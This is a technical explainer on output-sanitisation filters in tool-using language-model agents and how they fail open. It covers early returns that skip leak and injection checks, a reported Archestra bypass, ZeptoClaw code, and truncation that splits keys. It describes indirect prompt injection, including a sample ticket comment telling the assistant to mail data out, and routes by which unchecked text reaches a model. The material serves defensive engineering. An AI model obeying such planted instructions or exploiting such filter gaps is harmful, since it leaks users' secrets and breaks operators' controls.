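# Output filters that fail open in tool-using language models: early returns, skipped checks and their repair

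## What an output filter does and what failing open means

A large language model produces text, so it relies on a surrounding program to read files, search the web or send emails. The program runs these tools at the model's request and returns the results. Developers call the model and program together an agent. Before returning the results, many agents pass them through an output filter, which searches them for leaked passwords and keys, material the operator forbids, and instructions that an outsider has planted to steer the model. The filter fails open when it delivers text that its checks have not inspected. This can happen even when every check works, if a branch in the surrounding code, such as one that handles oversized output, returns before the checks have run.

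### The tool-use loop

In each round, the program sends the model its context, a block of text containing the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and a list of the available tools with a description of each. The model outputs either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, which gives the tool's name and arguments. The program parses the request, runs the tool and appends the result, called the tool output, to the context. It then sends the longer context to the model, which again outputs either a tool request or an answer. Error messages are also tool output, since they are appended to the context in the same way and can contain text from whatever server or file produced them.

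The model's context is a single sequence of text that holds the operator's instructions, the user's question and any web page a tool has fetched. Developers train models to give the first two priority, but nothing guarantees that they will. Anyone who can write to a place the agent reads can therefore put instructions in front of the model, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lists email threads, invoices, support tickets, calendars, code repositories and medical intake forms among the things a single agent may read. Outsiders write much of this material. In the paper's tests of an undefended agent, planted instructions achieved their aim in 31% of 629 cases from one public benchmark, AgentDojo, and in 92% of 2,000 cases from another, Agent Security Bench. These results show that the attack can work, but the agent ran on gpt-4o-mini,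 a small model from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would fall for the same text.

An agent can leak a secret without an attacker. If it reads an ordinary configuration file that contains an access key, the key stays in its context, and the model may repeat it in its answer, save it to memory or pass it to the next tool. Ma and Schmid conclude that checking the agent's final answer is too late, because the exposure happens as soon as the raw value enters a runtime that an attacker may control. In their tests on 496 cases from AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks inside multi-agent systems, the undefended setup leaked through messages between agents 93% of the time. A sink is a place where text gets delivered, such as these messages, logs, saved files, the user's screen, outside services or the model's own context.

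These are reasons to put the filter directly behind the tool. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a wrapper between the model and a tool server that uses MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools). The security firm reasons that a scan of the server at installation misses anything a later update introduces, while a wrapper can check every message before it enters the context. Whether the wrapper actually inspects the text on every route depends on its code.

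### One tool result, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent why last night's backup failed, and a tool fetches this support ticket (the parts in parentheses stand for real text):

```
Ticket 4471: backup stopped at 02:14
Error: upload refused, storage quota exceeded
Storage key: (a 40-character access key)
Guest comment: (a sentence asking the assistant to mail
the ticket to an outside address)
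```

The agent program passes the ticket to its output sanitisation pipeline, the sequence of steps that inspects and alters tool output before delivery. Published pipelines differ in their steps and order. ZeptoClaw, an agent program with public source code, has a validator, a leak detector, a policy module and a sanitizer. A comment at the top of the code describes them as a single pipeline that tool outputs pass through before reaching the model. Documentation for IronClaw, another agent program, shows, in order, a format validator, policy rules, a pattern-matching sanitizer and a wrapper. The walk-through here is a composite.

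A length limit comes first. It counts characters or bytes, and it is needed because a context has a finite size and every token costs money. Four short entries are well under any plausible limit, so the ticket passes unchanged. If the output were longer, this step might cut it, move it to a file or refuse it. The limit measures only size, so text that passes it may contain anything.

Leak detection searches for secrets. Many keys have a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of characters, and the detector has a list of patterns for them. The storage key matches one, so the detector masks it and reports "altered". Like the other checks, it can also report "clean", "blocked" or "not completed". For a private cryptographic key, it might withhold the whole ticket and report "blocked". "Not completed" covers a crash, a timeout, or input too large to scan.

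The policy check applies the operator's rules. A hospital might forbid patient numbers in a scheduling agent's context, and a company might forbid the contents of certain system files. The ticket breaks no rule, so the check returns a clean verdict. When text matches a rule, the check can block it or, if the rule permits, remove the offending part and report an alteration. ZeptoClaw's code defines separate types for the actions that follow a leak and a policy match, so the two checks can respond differently.

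Injection scanning looks for text written to instruct the model, and the guest comment matches. The right response is less obvious than it is for a key, because a security manual or a bug report may quote such sentences for good reason. Some pipelines therefore leave the sentence in place and attach a warning, which counts as an alteration. A stricter configuration blocks the ticket.

Last, the pipeline wraps the ticket, putting markers before and after it to identify everything between them as external data for the model. If the ticket contained a copy of the closing marker, the text after that copy would seem to be outside the wrapped section, so the wrapper has to escape such copies first. OpenClaw, also an agent program, additionally strips from wrapped content the special tokens that self-hosted models use to separate one speaker's turn from the next. According to its documentation,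 some model servers read those strings as real structure even in the middle of ordinary content, so a fetched page or an email could forge a turn of the conversation.

The model receives a ticket with a masked key, a flagged comment and markers around it. Only three of the five steps were checks. The other two, the length limit and the wrapper, don't look for secrets or planted instructions, but text that has passed through only those two looks as fully processed as text that has passed through all five.

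### Failing open and failing closed

A pipeline fails open if it delivers content even though a check broke, did not finish or never started. It fails closed if it withholds the content in those cases.

Failing open and failing closed can each be right. An electric lock on an office fire door should release when the power goes out, because the people inside matter more than the equipment. A bank vault should stay locked in the same power cut, because customers can wait until morning and stolen money may never be recovered. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the classic rules of computer security, illustrates safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which is closed to people on the street but lets anyone inside leave in an emergency. The terms "open" and "closed" are therefore only clear once we specify what the door protects and from whom.

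When a filter on tool output fails closed, the agent loses a result that was probably harmless. Failing open can leak a key or let the agent follow someone else's instructions, and the user may get no sign of it. Practitioners disagree about which of these risks should decide the default. Ma and Schmid chose to fail closed for actions that affect the outside world. In their design, the component that carries out these actions rejects any request whose approval it cannot verify. It also returns a reason code and a safe next step, such as saving a draft, so the task can continue after a refusal.

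### What the older security texts require

The problem predates agents by half a century. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study's central proposal was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a user's program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. Anderson required that any implementation be tamper-proof, always be invoked, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

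Anderson wrote that if designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. By the same reasoning, a branch that takes text around the leak detector is security code, even if its author didn't think of it that way, so a few lines that handle display length deserve the same scrutiny as the detector.

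Anderson's example of a system that broke the rule was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. For input and output, though, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off. Anderson argued that the operating system could not itself serve as the monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large for anyone to verify. The companion volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), says the check must apply to all programs, including the operating system.

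*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which bear directly on failing open. One is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority might have changed in between. Applied to an output filter, the principle is that every delivery to a sink must pass the check which that sink requires. This is an adaptation, because the 1975 paper is about who may use a piece of information and expressly excludes protection based on the content of data.

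The other principle, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that a system denies access unless a stated condition permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for it because mistakes are then easier to notice. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to make it refuse access, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in one that excludes tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They gave a similar reason for keeping protection code small. Ordinary use does not expose unwanted access paths, so someone has to find them by reading the code line by line.

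Every pattern scanner is badly designed by that standard, because it lists what to refuse and passes the rest. Designers can hardly avoid this, since nobody can list all acceptable web pages. They can still make the pipeline as a whole block by default, so that it delivers a text only once every required check has reported a verdict that permits delivery. If a check is skipped, the ticket is then not delivered, and a user who asked about a backup will notice that it is missing. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They regarded a violation as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to review the design carefully.

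The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software and hardware faults that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, has entries for both ideas, but neither fits a skipped check exactly. *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')", covers a product that, by design, responds to an error condition or failure by falling back to a less secure state than it could have. The example is a network switch. When its address table overflows, the switch may revert to behaving like a hub and broadcast traffic to every connected machine, including an eavesdropper's. Oversized tool output is a similar case, because too much data disables the protection in both. But the definition requires an error or a failure, and an early return for long text is arguably neither, since the program does what its author wrote.

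MITRE's *CWE-638*, "Not Using Complete Mediation", describes a product that does not check access rights every time a user accesses a resource, so the user may keep access after losing the right to it. The entry's advice applies to filters better than its definition does. MITRE recommends that developers identify all code paths that might reach a sensitive resource and, if possible, create a single interface that performs the checks. CWE-424, "Improper Protection of Alternate Path", is one of the narrower entries under CWE-638, and its title comes closest to describing a skipped check.

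In a public vulnerability database, GCVE's *CWE-636* page lists 129 vulnerabilities and its *CWE-638* page lists two. These counts don't measure how common the faults are, because both entries are very general and MITRE asks people to look for a more specific one before using either. One of the 129 is a June 2026 advisory (a duplicate, since withdrawn) on OpenClaw, whose handlers for the chat service Mattermost could fail open when the channel type was missing. That fault concerns chat channels rather than tool output, but it also arises from a case that the code did not handle safely.

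### A miss, an ignored finding and a skipped check

Suppose now that the storage key from the ticket has turned up in the model's context after all. Three different faults could explain it.

The leak detector may have run and missed the key, perhaps because its list had no pattern for that vendor or because a line break split the key in two. Every detector has such gaps, and some makers publish theirs. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization*, the documentation for the security company's tool server, describes a sanitiser that removes invisible characters and neutralises unsafe markup. According to Zscaler, the sanitiser does not evaluate the content of fields that administrators can edit, so a plain-language instruction in such a field reaches the model. Fixing a miss requires a better detector, or a second one of a different kind after it.

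Even when the detector runs and finds the key, the program may still fail to act on the result. The calling code might log the verdict and deliver the ticket anyway, or the detector might return a masked copy while a later line uses the original. Better patterns wouldn't help in either case because the detector already found the key, so the repair belongs in the code that receives the detector's result.

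Finally, the detector may never have run on this text, because a branch returned before the call or the text reached the model by another route. Such a path is a bypass, meaning that text reaches a sink without being inspected by a check required for that sink. A detector that catches 99 out of 100 keys in a benchmark catches none of the keys that take a bypass, so the only fix is to change the program's control flow.

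A miss, an ignored finding and a bypass are hard to tell apart from outside, since the same key leaks each time. A log of verdicts can distinguish them. A miss leaves a verdict of "clean", an ignored finding leaves "blocked" or "altered" alongside a record that the original text was delivered, and a bypass leaves no verdict. But if the program sets the verdict to "clean" at the start and relies on a check to change it, a check that never ran leaves the same record as one that ran and found nothing.

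## How an early return skips the checks below it

Two lines of ordinary code can create a bypass. The function below, an invented example, prepares tool output for the model.

```
1  def prepare(text):
2      if size(text) > 100_000:
3          return cut(text, 100_000) + NOTICE
4      text = mask_secrets(text)
5      if breaks_policy(text):
6          return WITHHELD
7      text = flag_instructions(text)
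8      return wrap(text)
```

`size` counts bytes, and `cut` keeps the first 100,000 of them. `NOTICE` is a fixed sentence telling the model that the output was longer. `WITHHELD` is a fixed sentence that replaces output that broke a policy rule. Line 4 detects leaks, line 5 checks policy and line 7 scans for injections. Line 3 returns from the function, so whenever it runs, all three checks are skipped.

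Suppose a tool reads a log file that contains a dummy key, `KEY-EXAMPLE-0000`, about 200 bytes from the start. One version of the log is 99,999 bytes long. The other is identical except for two extra bytes at the end, for a total of 100,001.

| Line | Log of 99,999 bytes | Log of 100,001 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Under the limit, continue at line 4 | Over the limit, continue at line 3 |
| 3 | Does not run | Drops one byte, adds the notice, returns |
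| 4 | Masks the key | Does not run |
| 5 | Finds no violation | Does not run |
| 7 | Finds no planted instructions | Does not run |
| 8 | Adds the markers, returns | Does not run |
| Model receives | The log with the key masked | The log with the key readable |

The cut removed one byte from the end of the file, far from the key. The early return also skipped the wrapper, so the model read the longer log without the markers that identify it as external data. A log of exactly 100,000 bytes would be safe, because line 2 tests whether the log exceeds the limit.

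Every helper in this program works. `mask_secrets` would have found the key, but line 4 didn't run, only because the text was over the length limit. An outsider who can edit a web page or file a support ticket can exceed that limit with ordinary prose. Logs, database exports and configuration dumps are often long anyway, and they sometimes contain keys.

### The repair, line by line

```
 1  def prepare(text):
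 2      notice = ""
 3      if size(text) > 100_000:
 4          text = cut(text, 100_000)
 5          notice = NOTICE
 6      text = mask_secrets(text)
 7      if breaks_policy(text):
 8          return WITHHELD
 9      text = flag_instructions(text)
10      return wrap(text) + notice
```

Line 2 is new and creates an empty notice, so that line 10 has something to add when the output is short. Line 3 is the old length test. Line 4 makes the same cut as before but stores the result in `text` instead of returning it. This is the repair, because the program now continues past the branch to line 6 with the shortened text. Line 5 records that the text was cut. Lines 6 to 9 are the old checks, unchanged. Line 10 puts the notice after the closing marker, because the program generates the notice, while everything between the markers came from outside.

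Given the log of 100,001 bytes, the repaired function drops the last byte, masks the key and returns the wrapped text with the notice. No check inspected the dropped byte, but none needed to, since that byte reaches no sink. (A secret that straddles the cut is a harder case, because the part that remains may no longer match any pattern.)

Leaving the `return` where it was and calling `mask_secrets` inside the length branch would mask the key in this example, but it would still skip the policy check and injection scanning. If the developer copied all three checks into the branch, they would have to keep two lists of checks in sync. Someone who adds a fourth check later will probably add it at the bottom, next to the others, where it won't run on long output.

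### What an early return delivers

The repaired function still returns early at line 8, before it scans for injections, whenever the text breaks a policy rule. This is harmless because the model then receives a sentence the developer wrote instead of any tool output.

An early return can deliver nothing, a fixed placeholder, or text derived from the tool output. Only derived text can make the return a bypass, because an empty result or a fixed placeholder contains nothing that needs checking. Derived text includes shortened copies, previews of the first few lines, summaries, and error messages that quote the input. Returning any of these early is safe only if every check that the sink requires has already run.

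ai-tool-guard is a TypeScript library that adds filters to tools. Its documentation, *output filtering*, gives an example of a size filter that returns the verdict "block" with a null output when a result exceeds 100,000 characters. The limit is almost the same as in the constructed function, and the filter returns just as early, but the model never sees the oversized result. The agent loses the whole result, including the part that would have fitted.

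Placeholders can also mislead the model about whether a tool ran. Archestra (2026) is a platform for running agents under policies that the operator sets. In a thread from its public support archive, a user had set the policy for a tool's results to "blocked" and asked the agent to create an issue on GitHub. The tool ran, and the program replaced its result with a notice that a policy had blocked the content. The model received only that notice and wrongly told the user that the action had not happened. No tool output leaked, but a user who believes such an answer may repeat the action. A placeholder stating that the tool ran and that only its result is missing would be less misleading.

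A pipeline can also stop at the first "block" verdict without creating a bypass, as long as no later check can overrule a block. Complete mediation requires checks only on text that reaches the model, so it does not cover blocked text. The remaining verdicts could still help an investigator. If the leak detector blocks a page because of a private key and the function returns immediately, the log will not show that the page also contained planted instructions. An operator who wants that record can run the remaining checks for logging only.

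Stopping at the first "clean" verdict is unsafe. A function that returned the text after a clean verdict from the leak detector would skip the policy check and injection scanning, even though that verdict is no evidence about whether the text contains planted instructions.

A real bypass of this kind was reported in the same support channel around 30 April 2026. Vadim Larin had set the result policy for a tool called `read_issue` to "blocked", but the request to the model still included the raw result when another setting was on. That setting treats the context as sensitive from the start of the chat. Larin traced the fault to a function that evaluates whether the context can be trusted. When the setting is on, a branch near the top returns before the function checks any result policy. When it is off, the function continues and, more than a hundred lines later, replaces a blocked result with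 the placeholder.

The fault is easy to misclassify because that return statement contained no tool output. The function returns a list of replacements for tool results. On the early path the list was empty, so the program sent the original text. A test for a bypass therefore has to check what reaches the sink, regardless of what the function returns.

A comment in the code that Larin quoted explains the shortcut. If the operator has already declared the context untrusted, the program marks it as untrusted immediately and skips the evaluation. This would be sensible if the evaluation only decided whether to trust the context, but it also enforced the operator's blocks, so the shortcut skipped those too. Turning on a setting that sounds like a precaution therefore disabled a stricter policy. The early path still marked the context as untrusted, which may restrict the agent's later tool calls,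 but by then the model has already received the text that should have been blocked.

The evidence for this fault is one user's reproduction and the accompanying code. Two members of the Archestra team thanked Larin or promised to look at the proposed fix, and neither disputed the report. The thread ends with Larin asking again for a review.

### A scan function that cuts and continues

ZeptoClaw 0.7.6 has a default limit of 100,000 bytes and handles long output correctly. If the text exceeds the limit, its `scan` function keeps the first 100,000 bytes and records a warning with the old and new sizes. It assigns the shortened text to the variable that the later steps read, as line 4 of the repaired function does. Because this branch contains no `return`, `scan` continues to the validator, leak detection, the policy check and injection scanning. The documentation for Zeph, another agent program,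 describes the same order for its sanitiser, which cuts content at 65,536 bytes before it looks for injected instructions.

The function has three early returns further down, as well as its normal exit.

| Exit | Checks that have run | Content returned | Marked as blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails | None | The text, shortened if it was too long | Yes |
| Leak detection finds a blocking match | Leak detection | Empty | Yes |
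| A policy rule blocks | Leak detection, policy check | Empty | Yes |
| End of the function | All that the operator has enabled | The text with any alterations | No |

The early returns for leaks and policy violations are sound. Leak detection looks for blocking matches before it masks anything, so a text with both an API key and a private key comes back empty rather than partly masked. When the function blocks a leak, however, it writes a field named `matched_text` to the audit log and to its list of warnings. If that field holds the secret itself rather than a masked excerpt, the function exposes the secret in both places, even though it withholds it from the model.

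The exit for failed validation is harder to judge. The validator looks for null bytes (characters with the value zero, which rarely occur in ordinary text), excessive whitespace and repetition. When validation fails, the function sets the "blocked" flag and returns the text itself before leak detection runs. Whether the text goes any further depends on the calling code. According to a comment on the flag, the caller should reject the content.

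Suppose a caller sends `scan(output).content` to the model without checking the flag. After a leak or a policy violation, this does no harm because the content is an empty string. After a failed validation, which a single null byte in a file can cause, the model receives up to 100,000 bytes that neither leak detection nor injection scanning has inspected. The published function is not a bypass by itself, because a caller that follows the comment delivers nothing, but it relies on every caller to follow it. The repair is to return an empty string from this exit too, as the other two already do.

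The validation exit also leaves less evidence than the leak and policy exits, which each write an entry to the audit log. It writes no entry and returns before the function reaches its final loop, which logs the warnings. It discards the truncation warning too, because it returns the validator's errors in place of the warnings collected so far. If a caller forgot the flag, `scan` would leave nothing in the log to explain the leak.

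Layered software often relies on callers to run checks, sometimes for practical reasons. ZeroClaw Labs' *Module tool_io* documents a component that shortens tool inputs and outputs for storage in a log. The component can't call the leak detector, because the detector is in a package built on top of it, so callers must scan the text first and pass in the masked version. If someone adds a caller that skips the scan, the component can't detect the omission, because it can't distinguish a masked string from a raw one.

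The policy check in ZeptoClaw has a different problem. A policy rule can have one of three actions, "block", "sanitize" and "warn". The "sanitize" action only adds a warning and sets the flag that marks the text as modified, and the text goes on to injection scanning unchanged. This is an ignored finding, since the check ran and matched. It is also misleading, because anybody who reads the result will see the text marked as modified and may conclude that the offending part is gone. The harm depends on which rules use "sanitize", and an operator who writes a new rule has good reason to expect from the name that the action removes the offending part.

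The result also cannot show that a check did not run. Operators can switch off leak detection or injection scanning in the configuration. One of the published tests switches off injection scanning, passes in a text that the scanner would normally flag, and confirms that the result has no warnings and no sign of modification. A harmless text would produce the same result with the scanner on. The whole safety layer also has a master switch, but `scan` ignores it. According to a comment in the tests, the caller is responsible for checking it. If a caller does not check the switch, the mistake is safe because it only causes checks to run that the operator did not want.

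Version 0.8.2 of ZeptoClaw keeps the order of steps and all three early returns. It adds an option to ignore named policy rules for a single call, which is useful when the text is program code that would trigger the rule against shell commands. This deliberate skip affects only the policy check, and only the rules that the caller names. A test confirms that the filter still blocks a private key when the caller has suppressed the shell rule. In the Archestra branch, by contrast, one setting switched off the evaluation of every result policy.

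The fault in the length branch of these versions is a crash, not a bypass. The program is written in Rust, which stores text as bytes, and many characters take up more than one. Slicing a string in the middle of such a character halts the operation with an error called a panic. The `scan` function cuts at byte 100,000 without checking whether that falls inside a character. At the default limit, an oversized text made entirely of three-byte Japanese characters will always trigger the panic, because 100,000 is not a multiple of three. The function then returns nothing, and the surrounding code determines what happens next. Version 0.9.2 of ZeptoClaw includes a separate helper for shortening tool output, with a test for text made of four-byte characters.

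### A function in a separately released package

The corresponding function in IronClaw is `sanitize_tool_output`. In version 0.22.0, the code that handles a finished tool call passes a successful result to this function and wraps whatever it returns, while error messages take a separate branch. If the function returned long output without checking it, the wrapped result would still look like checked output.

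The function's body is in a separate package, `ironclaw_safety`. In IronClaw 0.22.0, the main program's safety module file has a single line of code, which makes the package's contents available under the old name. The release page for NEAR AI's *nearai/ironclaw v0.15.0* (2026) lists `ironclaw_safety` 0.2.1 and version 0.25.0 of the main program as separate releases. A repair to the function could therefore appear in the package's history but not in the main program's.

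The *Release Notes* for IronClaw 0.26.0 list several security fixes. One adds scanning for secrets in inbound messages, and another makes a fallback for sandboxed extensions fail closed. No entry mentions `sanitize_tool_output` or a change to how the program truncates tool output. The notes therefore do not show the order of steps inside the function, whether its length branch returns early, or whether NEAR AI repaired such a fault in any version.

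### Apple's "goto fail"

The best-known precedent comes from Apple's code for encrypted connections. When a browser connects to a website, the site sends values for agreeing on an encryption key and, in some versions of the protocol, signs them. The browser must verify that signature, because otherwise somebody on the same network could pose as the site. In February 2014 Apple repaired an error, CVE-2014-1266, that had skipped this verification on iPhones and Macs. In simplified form, the faulty code looked like this:

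```
    if ((err = hash_values(params)) != 0)
        goto fail;
        goto fail;
    if ((err = finish_hash(digest)) != 0)
        goto fail;
    err = verify_signature(digest, signature);
fail:
    clean_up();
    return err;
```

Each step stores its outcome in `err`, where zero means success. If a step fails, `goto fail` jumps to the clean-up code at the bottom, and the function returns the error. Someone had duplicated one of these jumps. In C, an `if` without braces governs only the next statement, so the second `goto fail` was unconditional despite its indentation. It ran even when the previous step had succeeded and `err` was zero. The function then skipped `verify_signature`, cleaned up and returned zero, which its caller treated as a valid signature.

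The label's name made the code look safer than it was. Successful and unsuccessful runs both passed through `fail`, and only the value of `err` distinguished them. When the stray line jumped there, `err` was already set to "success", although the most important check had not run. With a fail-safe default, the function would have started from "not verified" and let only `verify_signature` change that, so the same stray line would have broken every affected connection. Instead, honest websites worked normally, because their signatures were valid even though the code didn't verify them.

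A compiler can warn about Apple's stray line because it made the code between the jump and the label unreachable. With the length branch in the constructed function, a compiler has no unreachable code to warn about, since lines 4 to 8 run for every output up to the limit. Both routes are valid code, so only someone who knows what the checks are for can tell that one of them is wrong.

### Why reviewers miss the branch

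Reviewers usually read a change as a list of added and removed lines. If a developer adds the length branch to a function that already has its checks, the change consists of two new lines about size. It doesn't remove the call to the leak detector, and a search of the file will still find all three checks. The reviewer would have to work out that the new lines affect when the old ones run, and the old ones may not be on the screen.

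The faulty version also follows a widely taught style: handle special cases at the top of a function and return immediately, so that the main case below stays free of nested conditions. This works well for most code, but in a filter it puts the exits above the checks, and oversized output looks like exactly the kind of special case to handle first.

A reviewer may also accept the branch because the reason given for it is true. The length branch is indeed there to save tokens. The code comment that Larin quoted was also correct about trust, but it left out the operator's blocks. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would need to know everything the skipped code does, including anything other developers added after the comment was written.

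Tests can also miss an early return that skips later checks. The published tests for ZeptoClaw's `scan` function include one for truncation, which sets the limit to 20 bytes and passes in a harmless sentence. It checks that the function marks the text as modified, warns about truncation and returns exactly 20 bytes. The tests for leaks and planted instructions all use strings under the default limit. If a later change made the length branch return its shortened text immediately, with the same warning and flag, all of these tests would still pass because none of them puts a secret inside an oversized output.

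## Truncation before or after scanning

The repaired `prepare` function cuts long output and then runs its checks on the part it keeps. It could instead check the whole output and cut afterwards. Both orders run every check, unlike the early return, but they differ in how much text they scan and in how they handle a secret that lies across the cut.

Truncating output before scanning it limits how much text the scanner has to search. The leak detector in ZeptoClaw 0.8.1 searches the text separately for each of its 15 patterns, so it reads 1.5 million bytes for a 100,000-byte output and 157 million for a 10 MiB output. If anything needs masking, the pipeline runs all 15 searches again. A computer can handle a 10 MiB output occasionally, but a tool that returns several gigabytes could stall the agent.

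Programs often shorten tool output for a different reason, though. Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits*, documentation for an agent library, points out that a tool result stays in the message history. The program therefore resends an oversized result with every later model request, and its tokens are billed each time. This is a reason to truncate the result before delivery, but the program can still scan the full result first, and the scan takes time only once.

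A limit further upstream can also make it practical to scan before truncating. Vallum is a program that runs shell commands for coding agents and filters their output. By default, version 0.3.1 captures at most 10 MiB from a command, so the amount of text to scan would be bounded. However, the capture limit also truncates the output before any scan, so it can still split a secret, though much later in the text.

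### A key across the cut

For example, a 51-character dummy key, `sk-` followed by 48 letters and digits, might start 20 characters before the cut. The program would then keep `sk-` and the next 17 characters and drop the other 31.

ZeptoClaw's pattern for this format requires `sk-` followed by at least 20 letters or digits, for a minimum of 23 characters. The truncated fragment is only 20 characters long, so the detector finds nothing and the model receives 17 of the 48 secret characters. If the scan ran before truncation, the detector would match the whole key and mask it.

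How much can leak this way depends on the detector's pattern. Another detector, whose source is on Docs.rs, a site that hosts documentation for Rust packages, requires `sk-` and 48 more characters, so it fails to match if the cut falls anywhere inside the key.

| Characters of the key before the cut | `sk-` and at least 20 more | `sk-` and 48 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 22 | Missed | Missed |
| 23 to 50 | Masked | Missed |
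| 51 | Masked | Masked |

If the looser pattern misses a truncated key, at least 29 characters remain unknown, far too many to guess. With the stricter pattern, the model may receive 50 of the 51 characters, and trying every letter and digit for the last one takes only 62 guesses. Truncating before scanning is therefore much less risky when the pattern's minimum length is well below the key's real length.

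Truncation causes less trouble with private keys, because ZeptoClaw looks only for the header line and blocks the entire text when it finds one. The detector therefore still blocks the text when the cut falls in the body of the key. If the cut falls in the header, it also removes the body, so none of the key is left to leak.

This reasoning assumes that the program keeps only the beginning of the text. By default, a function in ZeptoClaw 0.9.2 keeps up to 10,240 bytes from the beginning and 2,048 from the end, with a notice in between. If the dummy key lies across the start of the final part and the cut removes exactly `sk-`, all 48 secret characters survive, neither pattern matches them, and anyone who knows the format can restore the prefix. A private key can likewise lose its header and keep most of its body. The function does not determine whether leak detection runs before or after it,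 but with this kind of cut, scanning only afterwards is clearly worse.

A simple improvement is to move each cut to a space or line break, since keys like the dummy key contain neither. Vallum 0.3.1 sets truncation by the number of lines at the head and tail, which avoids splitting keys that fit on one line. But it also caps the length of individual lines, because some output, such as compressed JSON, may have no line breaks. Cutting a line to fit that cap can again split a key.

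### Scanning in overlapping windows

A program can scan a text of any length without processing it all at once by dividing it into overlapping windows. If the longest possible match is L characters long, an overlap of L−1 characters puts every match wholly inside at least one window.

To see why, let each window have W characters, so that each starts W−L+1 characters after the one before. Take any match, and the last window that starts at or before the match does. If that window starts at position a, the next one starts at a+W−L+1, so the match starts no later than a+W−L. It has at most L characters and therefore ends by a+W, where the window ends. (The final window runs to the end of the text, so nothing can extend past it.)

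If a text of 1,000,000 characters is scanned in windows of 100,000 with an overlap of 1,000, a new window starts every 99,000 characters. The 11 windows start at 0, 99,000, 198,000 and so on up to 990,000, and the last has only 10,000 characters. Together they contain 1,010,000 characters, so the overlap adds 1% to the text scanned. With this overlap, any match of up to 1,001 characters fits entirely inside at least one window. If the dummy key starts at position 99,980, the first window ends 20 characters into it, but the second runs from 99,000 to 198,999 and contains all of it.

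Windows limit the memory and time that each call to the detector needs, but not the total work. When the program will deliver only the first 100,000 characters, it can scan a little past that limit. If the longest possible match is 51 characters, it scans the first 100,050 and then discards the last 50.

Masking makes both methods easier to get wrong. In ZeptoClaw, a masked key keeps its first and last four characters with three asterisks between them, so the dummy key shrinks from 51 characters to 11. If a program masks one such key and then cuts the shorter text at 100,000 characters, it delivers 40 characters from beyond the original limit. These may include the start of a second key that the scan covered only in part. The program should apply the limit to positions in the original text.

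When a program scans overlapping windows, masking each match as it is found can prevent a match in the next window. Suppose the first window ends 30 characters into the dummy key. The looser pattern matches those 30 characters, so the program masks them. The second window would have contained the whole key, but it now contains asterisks followed by the last 21 characters, which match no pattern. To avoid this, the program can collect all matches from the unaltered text, merge those that overlap, and mask them at the end.

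The guarantee also requires matches to have a maximum length, and many patterns don't set one. Only four of the 15 in ZeptoClaw do, and the largest maximum is 40 characters. For the looser `sk-` pattern, an overlap of 22 characters ensures that some window contains the 23 characters needed to trigger it. The key may continue past that window, though, so the program has to find where the key ends before masking it.

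No fixed overlap is enough for other patterns. A JSON Web Token, a common format for login credentials, has three parts separated by dots, and the pattern in ZeptoClaw sets a minimum length for each part but no maximum. The pattern matches only when a window contains both dots and the start of the third part, but the first two parts can be longer than any fixed overlap. A scanner can handle this by carrying its partial match from one window to the next.

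Overlap also doesn't help when meaning depends on passages that are far apart. A page might define a harmless-looking term near the top and use it in an instruction 300,000 characters later. A policy might allow a patient's name and a diagnosis separately but forbid them in the same document. A check that judges each window separately would pass every window in both cases. Classifiers that accept only short inputs have this problem even with texts of moderate length.

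### Checking the text in its delivered form

A verdict applies only to the exact text that the check read. If a later step changes the text, the verdict may no longer hold. Every check a sink requires must therefore cover the text in the form the program delivers.

Cutting the end off a text after scanning it is compatible with this rule, at least for leak detection. A pattern that matches nothing in the full text also matches nothing in any continuous piece of it, unless the pattern depends on the characters around the match. The program should still cut the text before wrapping it in markers, because a later cut could remove the closing marker.

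Decoding after a scan breaks the rule. A hyphen can be encoded as `&#45;` in a web page's source, so the dummy key would begin `sk&#45;` there. The detector finds no match, a later step converts the page to plain text, and the model receives a readable key. Decoding before the scan fixes this. If the program never decodes the page, the model may still be able to read the key, but that fault is a miss.

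Removing characters can join two harmless pieces of text into a match. For instance, a search tool that highlights results may insert a colour code directly after `sk-`, which interrupts the pattern. Stripping colour codes after the scan would then restore the key. Vallum strips them before scanning for secrets, and Zeph deletes null bytes and other control characters before scanning for planted instructions.

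Replacing a character with a space is not always safer than deleting it. LangChain's *sanitize control chars*, a function for cleaning untrusted text, deletes invisible characters but replaces other control characters with spaces so that unrelated pieces of text don't join. But if a control character sits in the middle of a real key, the space leaves two halves that no pattern matches, although the model can read both. Scanning after deleting the character would find the key.

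tokf, a tool that shortens command output by configurable rules, compares the text before and after its filter has run. It warns if the result contains an injection pattern or hidden character that the raw text did not. One of its tests has a filter turn a harmless build report into text with a planted instruction, and the tool flags it. Another passes along an instruction that was already in the raw text, and the tool raises no warning. The comparison therefore detects damage done by the filter itself, and an agent still needs an ordinary injection scan on the result.

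A notice added after scanning is harmless if it consists of fixed words and numbers. ZeptoClaw's helper for shortening tool output adds only the limit it reached and how much it omitted. ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management* describes a header with the original size and, if the program has stored the full result, an identifier that reveals nothing about the contents. But when the shell tools in Zagens, another agent program, truncate output, they keep up to 80 informative-looking lines from the end. Those lines are tool output, so the checks have to run after truncation.

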